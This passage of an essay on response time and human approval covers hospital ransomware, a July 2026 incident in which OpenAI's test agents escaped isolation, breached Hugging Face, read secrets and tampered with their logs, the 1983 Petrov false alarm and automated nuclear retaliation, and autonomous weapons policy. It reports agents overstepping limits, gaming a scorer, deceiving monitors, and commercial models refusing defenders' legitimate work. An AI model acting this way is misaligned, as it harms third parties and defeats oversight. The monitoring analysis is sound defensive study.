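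Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Nobody can take back stolen patient records, and criminals may encrypt or destroy the hospital's own copies. If an attack reaches the records in 15 minutes and the manager on call takes 20 to answer the phone, approval will come too late to protect the records. A rule based only on whether the shutdown is reversible would not account for the harm from waiting.

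The hospital can avoid part of the problem by dividing the shutdown into smaller actions. It might let software cut the link between office computers and clinical systems automatically, while the manager decides on a complete shutdown. Staff would have to test this in advance, in case the pharmacy depends on a computer in the office network.

It can also give the manager more time. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now attack backups so that victims cannot recover. He recommends keeping backups separate from the organisation's main login system, in a form that nobody can alter. With such backups, the hospital would be much less likely to lose its records for good if the manager took 20 minutes to answer, though it could still lose its network for days and the attackers could still publish what they stole.

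## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: how long it took to notice OpenAI's agents

In the hospital example, the alarm goes off at once and the delay comes while a manager gets to the phone, but in July 2026 the delay came before the alarm. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and work through a task by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

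The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. It relied on isolation to contain the agents, which were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for another way to pass.

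Most of the times given here come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account for the research organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had improvised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

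The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The evidence for when OpenAI's staff noticed things therefore comes largely from the company itself, although it says it hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

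### From the first connection to the last shutdown

| Time in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8th, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 8th, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board |
| 11th, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives them confidential data |
| 11th, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13th, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts their network access |
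| 16th | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents they were |
| 17th | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19th, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19th, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20th | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21st | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23rd to 29th | OpenAI shuts down the models related to the one that led the attack |

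The sources disagree on a few details, but the differences don't change the length of the delay by much. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), compiled from a talk by OpenAI, dates the company's first enquiry to 16 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, possibly slightly before the alert.

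OpenAI connected its agents to the attack almost by accident. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack it had disclosed four days earlier.

### Eleven days without an alarm

If we date the fault from the agents' first connection to the internet on 8 July, detection took 11 days and 12 hours. OpenAI began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. That time includes diagnosis and decision, but OpenAI's report doesn't separate the two or give the time when a person first read the alert. Detection took 98 per cent of the time until OpenAI began stopping the tests, so a program that diagnosed the problem and decided instantly would have saved only the other 2 per cent.

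How long the shutdown took depends on what counts as stopping. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, but its report doesn't give the hour when the last active run ended. By 23 July, the company believed it had shut down everything that used the family of models behind most of the attack. On 25 July, it halted all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. It then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after it had connected its agents with the attack. A company needs an accurate list of a model's copies and versions before it can switch them all off.

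Staff did not need to react at machine speed to protect Hugging Face. The agents first got confidential data from a Hugging Face server more than 76 hours after they connected to the internet. If an alert had gone off when they connected, and OpenAI had taken the same five and a half hours to act, it would have begun stopping the tests almost three days before the break-in. The agents took over another company's rented server sooner, but still more than a day after they reached the internet.

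But five and a half hours was too slow to protect OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43 on 19 July, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including keys, from one of the company's stores. By 16:48, an agent had created an administrator account. A quicker diagnosis or decision would have helped.

The alert concerned this intrusion into OpenAI's systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. That attack had ended almost six days before the alert. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, the company might have taken much longer to find out about the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so somebody would probably have made the connection eventually, but we can't tell when.

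The companies still lacked a full diagnosis after comparing notes. Hugging Face's July timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. METR acknowledges that fully investigating such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI could stop the tests without establishing the agents' motive, just as the exchange in Chicago could pause trading without knowing why prices had fallen.

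### What OpenAI's staff had seen in May and June

On 12 May, before the 11 days began, agents first left messages for one another in a store of software packages that OpenAI let them use. By 26 May, they were also reaching the internet through the store. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report does not describe any action to stop either.

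On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and found the agents using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents kept their access for another week, until they overloaded the store and it failed late on 4 July.

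OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, built a new one without the known flaws and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Within a day, agents were on the internet again. When the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response lacked a crucial part of the diagnosis because they had not yet grasped that the message board existed or why it mattered. The responders on 27 June had already found it.

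In June, the longest delay came from a human decision. Detection took 28 hours at most, and the responders knew which test was responsible, but the decision to let it run gave the agents eight more days. The people on call made the wrong decision rather than a slow one, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so an alert about hacking looks normal.

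An automatic rule to halt any test after such an alert would have done better than the staff, which is a fair point for someone who wants fewer human decisions. But people who argue from speed want to remove human decisions so that a machine can carry on, and this rule would override people to stop one.

Stopping would also have cost relatively little, because a test has no opponent who gains from a pause. Suppose halting the test wastes $50,000 of computing and a break-out does $5 million of harm. By the same calculation as for the isolated laptop, OpenAI should halt the test if the chance of a break-out is above about 1 per cent. A company racing its rivals may value the lost time more highly, but even if a halt cost $500,000, a chance above about 9 per cent would justify it.

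Waiting may also have affected the agents' behaviour. According to Willison, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, when the message board was still open. That model later drove most of the attack. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply during one of the model's training runs. If the company had closed the board when its staff saw it in May, the model would have had less chance to learn this behaviour, though it might have found another channel.

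Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as intended) as of security. That is a reasonable account of the cause, but the models' behaviour does not explain why the June test kept running after people had looked into it.

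Legal responsibility is less clear. The security expert Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the main American law against hacking, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a lab. A commenter on Schneier's blog replied that intent would be harder to prove this time. Neither OpenAI's report nor the METR investigation suggests that anyone at the company meant the agents to attack Hugging Face.

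### Discovery and disclosure

A company may discover an incident long before the public hears of it, so the table below gives both dates for the four episodes that led up to or made up the July incident. Two rows describe the same attack, first as Hugging Face saw it and then as OpenAI did.

| Episode | Began | First noticed | Stopped | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board | 12 May | about 26 May | 5 July | 5 August |
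| Takeover of the package store | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | 5 August |
| Break-in, as seen by Hugging Face | 11 July | by 13 July | 13 July | 16 July |
| Escape and attack, as seen by OpenAI | 8 July | 19 July | from 19 July | 21 July |

After noticing a problem, OpenAI took about 40 days to stop it in the first episode and eight days in the second. In the last, it took five and a half hours to begin stopping it. Whether the main problem was that nobody was looking at the right signal therefore depends on the date you count from. Almost all the time counted from 8 July went on detection, but if you count from 12 May, about four fifths of the 68 days before OpenAI began stopping the tests came after somebody there had seen part of the problem.

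OpenAI publicly disclosed the July attack the day after it made the connection. The earlier episodes took much longer to become public. Fortune (2026) dates OpenAI's first public mention of the message board to a talk on 5 August, ten weeks after the internal team saw an agent using it. However, OpenAI privately told the maker of the package store on 6 July about the flaw that agents had exploited in June, so a late public statement doesn't always mean that nobody was warned.

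A warning could also have helped Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents found access tokens that six of its users had left exposed on the internet and used some of them to create files on its site. OpenAI does not say when it learned of this. It has found no evidence that the activity was connected with the July attack, but knowing about it might still have led Hugging Face to watch for agents using its users' tokens.

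### Hugging Face's weekend

OpenAI was supervising its own test, but Hugging Face was in a contest with attackers it could not switch off. The part of the attack that hit Hugging Face took place mostly on a Saturday and Sunday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 7,677 actions on the Saturday, or one every 11 seconds, though many of the early ones were preparations on other systems. According to Forlini, most of the agents' actions during the campaign failed.

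Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and cut off the agents less than 58 hours after it first lost confidential data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorted the company's security signals and that the links between them revealed the attack, but doesn't say when. Several tools had produced signals, according to noze, but Hugging Face's system had rated their severity too low. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

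Hugging Face then used AI to diagnose the attack by analysing more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of days. It first lost some time, though it doesn't say how much, because commercial models refused much of the work. Their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers and now advises other defenders to have one ready before an incident.

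The agents' individual actions happened at machine speed, as Hugging Face says of the attack, but the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from running code on one server to controlling several groups of servers. A person who received an alert when that code first ran would have had most of Saturday night to respond. The attack therefore doesn't show that defenders must give up human approval, although a team that waited until Monday would have responded too late. Even an immediate response to that alert would have been too late to protect the data that the agents obtained on Saturday morning.

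### Pauses and tighter isolation

OpenAI's first changes were pauses. It shut down the models most involved and said it had also paused some training of its latest models in response to the attack, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. It blocked ExploitGym altogether and did not let less risky hacking tests restart automatically. A pause helps only if people use the time to understand what happened and repair the flaws. The tests had stopped before, in early July, but the new restrictions failed within a day of the restart.

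The company also reduced what agents can reach. It removed the package store from this part of its research systems and now bars high-risk tests from using the internet, though it provides a controlled store of copied pages that some tasks need. Agents' code must run in stronger isolation, with two separate layers of network controls. These restrictions should lengthen the time to harm, because an agent that gets past one layer should still meet another.

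The agents were under restrictions in July, but they got out through one of the few services they were allowed to use. Restrictions therefore work best with an alarm that goes off when an agent first gets around one, because even a stronger barrier gives people more time only if they know an agent is trying to break through it.

For the later steps of the response, OpenAI is also building tools to find and halt tests by type, agent or task, which would have helped in the nine-day search for running copies. It also plans to specify who may decide to pause or end an activity. In June, people had the alert they needed, but no clear rule required them to stop the activity in response.

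### What automated monitoring adds

Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take one person 194 hours, or about 24 working days. The volume of agents' work is growing. Fortune reported OpenAI's claim that its agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. People cannot read all of it, so OpenAI is expanding a system that uses software to examine the agents' work.

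The software reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It looks for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around security. OpenAI had used such monitoring before, but mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff, not on research tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI now wants to monitor every use of a model that has access to tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected.

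People on call day and night receive the most severe alerts and can end the test. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, OpenAI investigated for five and a half hours before it began stopping the tests. Under the new rule, an alert at 12:03 should have led to a pause by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets.

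OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Knight Capital lacked this kind of pre-set limit. Stopping automatically suits tests well because the company can usually run them again, but it would be more dangerous if an agent were halfway through repairing a hospital's computers.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. With a day's notice, even the five and a half hours it took on 19 July would have been fast enough. OpenAI's estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. When one found the message board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

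But this is OpenAI's assessment of its own system, based on an incident its researchers had already studied. The company says hindsight helped it get better at finding this type of behaviour. A better test would use kinds of misbehaviour that the system's designers had not seen, and report how many the monitor missed and how many harmless runs it flagged.

The July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues, so even a low rate of false alarms could create a lot of work. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 100 of 30,000 harmless runs, staff would receive 300 alerts, and spending half an hour on each would take 150 hours. They would soon learn to dismiss alerts quickly, much as Knight's staff ignored their error emails. At one false alarm in 1,000 runs, the alerts would take a more manageable 15 hours.

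Missed warnings may matter less when many agents misbehave at once. If a monitor had only a 1 per cent chance of catching each of the 700 agents that took part in the attack, and those chances were independent, it would catch at least one 99.9 per cent of the time. But agents that share a method of hiding will tend to escape detection together, and the agents in July were sharing methods.

The agents extensively researched how to alter the records of their own work, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained small successful alterations, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, and that the agents rarely tried to deceive human reviewers.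 These findings are reassuring about this incident, but they are weaker evidence about agents that know they are being monitored and have a reason to deceive the monitor.

The alarm system also has to be out of the agents' reach. The secrets they read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but people can't rely on an alarm that a misbehaving agent can switch off.

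The METR investigators had the same reliability problem. They had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". The agents were especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs. Either is a good reason to stop a test, so confusing the two matters little when deciding whether to stop, but it could easily mislead someone trying to find the cause.

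An overseer can test a monitor by planting known violations in ordinary runs, without telling the staff on call, and timing the response. OpenAI is adding traps to reveal intruders and automated probes that regularly test its controls. If such a probe tries to reach a forbidden site at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the company can measure how long it takes to alert someone and stop the test. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed, because it won't send them the cases it missed.

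## Nuclear warning: the 1983 false alarm and proposals for automatic retaliation

OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until 11 days after its agents had reached the internet, but a nuclear early-warning system has to raise one within minutes. Its worst mistake would be to report missiles that do not exist. A Soviet system did this on 26 September 1983, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. In 2019, two American analysts argued that warning times were becoming so short that the United States might need a computer to order nuclear retaliation.

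### The minutes between warning and launch

A missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia and about 15 from a submarine near the coast. The United States keeps its long-range land-based missiles in silos, fixed underground launchers that an attack could destroy. A president who wants to be sure of using these missiles has to launch them before the attacking missiles land. Strategists call this launch on warning.

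Global Zero (2020), which campaigns against nuclear weapons, estimates that an American satellite would detect a Russian launch after about a minute. In a declassified 1975 report published by the National Security Archive (2019), RAND allowed about seven minutes from a president's decision until the American missiles reached high altitude. On those figures, 22 minutes remain for confirming the attack, finding the president, explaining the options and deciding, or seven if the attack comes from a nearby submarine. Analysts put the president's share at less than ten minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

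Only the US president can order a nuclear launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that nobody else has to agree to the order, and that nobody can take it back if the alarm turns out to be false.

Shorter missile flight times make software look more attractive, because it could compare the sensor reports and choose a response in seconds. But the deadline for responding applies only to weapons that the attack would destroy. The Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis and that missiles on submarines might survive, so a president could delay the response. According to a critique from the Carter administration, also in the National Security Archive's collection, a president could decide within a few minutes, but policy should not require it.

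### What the satellites reported

In 1983, Soviet ground radars could give leaders up to 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. The new Oko satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellites detected a missile's hot exhaust against black space, and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle to avoid sunlight reflected from clouds.

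Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, a satellite, the Sun and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds probably reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, but it fits with the Soviet Union apparently adding a satellite afterwards to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

Petrov was in command of the bunker that checked the satellites' warnings. A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert at its highest level of reliability, then reported four more missiles. Petrov told BBC News (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that at first he could not move. He then phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded. He later put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50.

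He doubted the alarm for several reasons. He had been trained to expect a massive American attack, and five missiles could do little damage. An alert had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he found it suspicious that this one had come through so strongly. Other operators told him they had seen no missiles.

That last reason is weaker than it sounds, because ground radars could not see missiles below the horizon and so would have shown nothing in the first few minutes of a real attack either. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, points out that Petrov's interviews also differ on whether the rules let him use what the other operators told him.

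The small number of missiles was better evidence, but officers could not have caught every false alarm that way. In November 1979, somebody loaded a realistic training tape into the American warning computer, and screens at three command posts showed a huge Soviet attack. An officer who reasoned as Petrov did would have believed it. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the Americans cancelled the alert within minutes because they checked the raw satellite data and the radars, and neither showed an attack.

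### Whether Petrov prevented a war

BBC News writes that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983, and that Petrov may have saved the world. Pavel Podvig, one of Forden's co-authors, disagrees in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2022). The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command. At least three higher levels assessed it (the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff), and only those at the very top could decide to act.

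Podvig argues that even if everyone had believed the alarm, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate, and would not have launched until it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. In the PIR Center's account, a retired Russian general says the satellites were still being tested and were not yet part of the system for ordering a launch.

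Podvig's best evidence is the design of the warning system. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, Podvig (2003) explains that the radars did not cover the north and north-west, and that the satellites could not detect launches from American submarines. A country that planned to launch on warning would hardly have accepted such gaps.

This makes it unlikely that Petrov alone prevented a war. But Podvig goes too far in saying that somebody above Petrov would certainly have recognised the alarm as false. Frightened leaders do not always follow doctrine, and Soviet leaders were frightened that year. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that worries about war reached the Politburo. A preliminary command could also have been dangerous in itself if the Americans had noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire. Podvig accepts that nobody knows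 what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack, and that Petrov did not know either.

In Boyd's terms, Petrov contributed orientation. The satellite's observation was false, and the computer had already misread it. Faster decisions would only have meant acting on that mistake sooner. A computer able to order retaliation by itself could have done so before the radars had time to show that no missiles were coming.

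Petrov's good decision doesn't show that people usually make good ones. He thought that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. If he was right, whether the false alarm was reported as an attack depended on who was on duty.

### The value of waiting

The formula for isolating a laptop also applies to a missile warning, but here a mistaken action does far more harm than a delay. Let *S* be the benefit of firing at once rather than later if the attack is real, and *W* the harm of firing at a country that has not attacked. Firing at once is better only if the probability that the warning is real exceeds *W*/(*S* + *W*). If *W* is 1,000 times as large as *S*, a leader should fire at once only if the warning is more than 99.9 per cent likely to be real.

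Petrov put the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent. Suppose he could wait for a radar that detects 99 per cent of real attacks and reports an attack 1 per cent of the time when there is none. If the radar detects nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to 1 per cent. If it detects missiles, the chance rises to 99 per cent, which is still too low to justify firing.

The radar adds this much only if its errors are independent of the satellite's. In 2003, two Patriot batteries in Iraq reported the same non-existent missile, perhaps because of the same interference. To guard against shared errors, the American warning system uses two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

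The size of *S* depends mainly on which weapons would survive. If submarines can still retaliate the next day, waiting does little harm. If the attack would destroy every weapon or kill everyone able to give orders, waiting could mean no retaliation at all. Even then, retaliation would not undo the attack. Its value lies mostly in deterring the attack beforehand, which the formula doesn't include because it starts when the alarm sounds.

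### Lowther and McGiffin's proposal

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, start from deterrence. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An adversary will not attack if it believes the United States can detect an attack, decide on a response and carry it out.
2. New Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and cruise missiles that are hard to detect, leave less time for this. One type might arrive six minutes after launch.
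3. The existing command system may be too slow for a president to make a considered decision and transmit the order.
4. An adversary that notices this may think a surprise attack could succeed.
5. The other remedies have serious drawbacks. They are building forces that can absorb a first strike, attacking first on strong intelligence, or placing missiles close enough to give the adversary equally little time.
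6. The United States may therefore need an artificial intelligence system that detects an attack, selects a response from options the president has already approved and orders it.

The proposal is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin admit that artificial intelligence fails in many ways, and they say their main concern is the loss of decision time, not which remedy the country chooses.

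The president would still have a role in choosing the responses in advance, much as people set a limit on a trading program. But triggering this system by mistake would start a nuclear war, whereas a mistaken trading limit stops a program for a few minutes. The system would also replace the kind of human judgment Petrov made about whether an attack was really happening.

### False alarms

Several warning systems have failed in ways their designers did not expect. In June 1980, seven months after the training-tape alarm, a faulty computer chip made American screens show two attacking missiles, then none, then 200. In 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket looked like an American submarine missile, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear communications case. If an automatic system had a 1 per cent chance of launching by mistake each year, the chance of at least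 one mistaken launch over 50 years would be about 40 per cent.

Lowther and McGiffin could reasonably answer that a program could be designed to launch only if satellites and radars both showed a massive attack. According to Forden, this rule would have prevented a launch in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995. People followed much the same rule when they cancelled the two American alerts, and a computer could apply it faster.

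But waiting for the radars uses up the time that automation was meant to save. Under a strict rule, an enemy could also prevent retaliation by destroying the satellites. If the system instead treated the loss of its sensors as a sign of attack, a technical failure could start a war.

In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to the proposal, O'Brien (2019) expects sensors to be least reliable when they matter most. Before a war, an adversary has every reason to feed them false data, and once fighting starts it may destroy them. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that mastered the board game Go, though they concede that nuclear war offers no repeated practice to learn from. O'Brien points out that, unlike sensor data, the positions of the stones on a Go board are never in doubt.

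O'Brien would still use automation to help people understand a warning. In 1962, American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a suspected nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis was over. Software that connected them in time would have given the president better information and left the decision to him.

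### Forces that can wait

O'Brien also disputes the second premise. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which glides towards its target after a rocket launches it, is slower over a long distance than a ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time. Submarines carrying cruise missiles could already threaten Washington during the Cold War. American missile submarines are always at sea, so a surprise attack on land would not destroy them.

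This is a strong reply to fears about losing the silos but a weaker one to fears about losing the president, because submarines need an order to launch. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes American command and communications as acutely vulnerable. O'Brien therefore suggests mobile command posts, backup communications, an aircraft that could refuel to keep the president aloft longer, or sealed instructions for submarine captains. These would protect the ability to retaliate without requiring anyone to act on a doubtful warning, though sealed instructions would leave a captain to judge whether the government still existed.

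### The effect on an opponent

Supporters can argue that an adversary who knows retaliation is automatic has less reason to attack. But the machine might also fire by mistake, and that risk might lead the adversary to rush to attack first in a crisis or to build a similar system.

The Soviet Union's fears in 1983 make this a serious concern. Its intelligence service had been running an operation since 1981 to detect signs of a Western first strike. O'Brien thinks fear also led Russia to develop its newer weapons, because Russia worries that American precision weapons and missile defences could together make a first strike possible. If so, an automatic American system would increase the fear that led Russia to develop the weapons the system was meant to counter.

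Russia might find it harder than the United States to check an alarm. In December 2025, headlines in the *Blog archive* of the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces described Russia's early-warning satellites as "not in good shape". Poor sensors give a country more reason both to worry about missing an attack and to distrust an alarm.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed a partly automatic system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. Lowther and McGiffin rely on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, which describes it as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. Soviet leaders were to activate Perimeter only if they feared losing command of their nuclear forces, and it would then launch the remaining missiles. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that the system still works and that Russia has improved it.

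Hoffman describes duty officers in a deep bunker who would still have had to send the launch order after Perimeter was activated. By his account, the system could not launch a nuclear strike on its own. Outsiders cannot check whether Russia has kept those officers.

Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that their system would go much further than Perimeter, because it would assess the threat and choose the response itself. Perimeter might even reduce the pressure to act quickly, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would have to happen, and if it was real, the country could still retaliate after the leader's death. But an accident during the wait, such as an explosion combined with a communications failure, might look like the attack Perimeter was built to answer.

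### Commitments to human control

In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress stated as policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

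The joint statement is incompatible with a system like the one Lowther and McGiffin propose, but it gives neither country a way to check the other's computers. It also concerns the decision itself, while the 1983 mistake arose earlier, in the information leaders would have used to decide. The 2022 review covers that earlier stage because it includes actions that inform the president.

Having a person there may still achieve little. Johnson, writing for CSIS, cites studies showing that people defer to machines more when stressed and short of time. A president with six minutes to decide and a report of "highest" reliability would be in that position.

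It is less clear how firm the American policy is in late 2026. A new administration can replace the 2022 review without asking Congress. Repealing Section 1638 would require another act of Congress, but the section states a principle and sets no test that individual programs must pass. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, said his command would use artificial intelligence to speed up human decisions while keeping a person in the loop.

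The US nuclear command system consists of about 250 systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and the Pentagon is replacing many of them. In 1979, officers could reject the false attack on their screens because they had access to the raw sensor data. If the new software shows commanders only its conclusion, they will find it much harder to reject a false alarm.

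## Autonomous weapons policy: speed as a reason to remove human approval

American policy calls for a person to be involved in the decision to use nuclear weapons. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon relies on Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its text requires less than a human in the loop, although officials often say that it keeps one there. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

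### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve each shot.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human action. It is operator-supervised if its operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition is equivalent to the latency test, except that it doesn't specify a number of seconds.

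Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The officials check the design, testing, training and legal review. They approve the weapon and its intended use, after which it may fire without further human approval. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the directive does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and reports no known deployment of one by the United States. That may well be true of the weapons in service, but the directive's text would allow such a weapon if the officials approved it.

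Some weapons skip the senior review. The most important exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. This is sensible because waiting for approval is most dangerous during such attacks, but the latency test is also hardest to pass then. If ten missiles arrive in a minute, a crew may be unable to stop a mistaken shot before it hits something, and the system then hardly counts as operator-supervised, which the exemption requires. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

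The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed platforms or software that is not part of a weapon system. An officer who approves a name from a list like Lavender's after 20 seconds has still selected the target, so the missile fired at that target can count as semi-autonomous. The directive's requirements apply mainly to the missile rather than to the list that supplied the name.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving the phrase about human judgment as unclear as it was in 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington research organisation, notes that the phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations talks, so changing it would have been very significant. In 2016, the American mission to the UN defended the phrase's flexibility, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

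That defence is partly reasonable, because a gun that shoots down missiles over a ship needs different supervision from a drone that hunts for vehicles. But a standard can vary with the situation and still be precise enough to check. The Pentagon could require every approval to state how many seconds an operator will have in which to stop a mistaken engagement, and how many engagements one operator may supervise. A tester could then determine whether a weapon had failed to meet those requirements.

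### Faster doctrine and faster approvals in 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In his strategy memo, he also told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In April, the military approved new targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document for a report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as ones where a person initiates actions, and future systems as ones where AI initiates them while people monitor. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

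This is the argument from speed in official doctrine, though the word "may" makes it a forecast rather than an order. The same document warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be true now even if the doctrine is right about the future, but the Pentagon decides which decisions are critical. An official went further, telling NOTUS that under the directive a person "has always been in the loop" whenever the military used such technology. If this means that the directive requires a person in the loop, the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts it.

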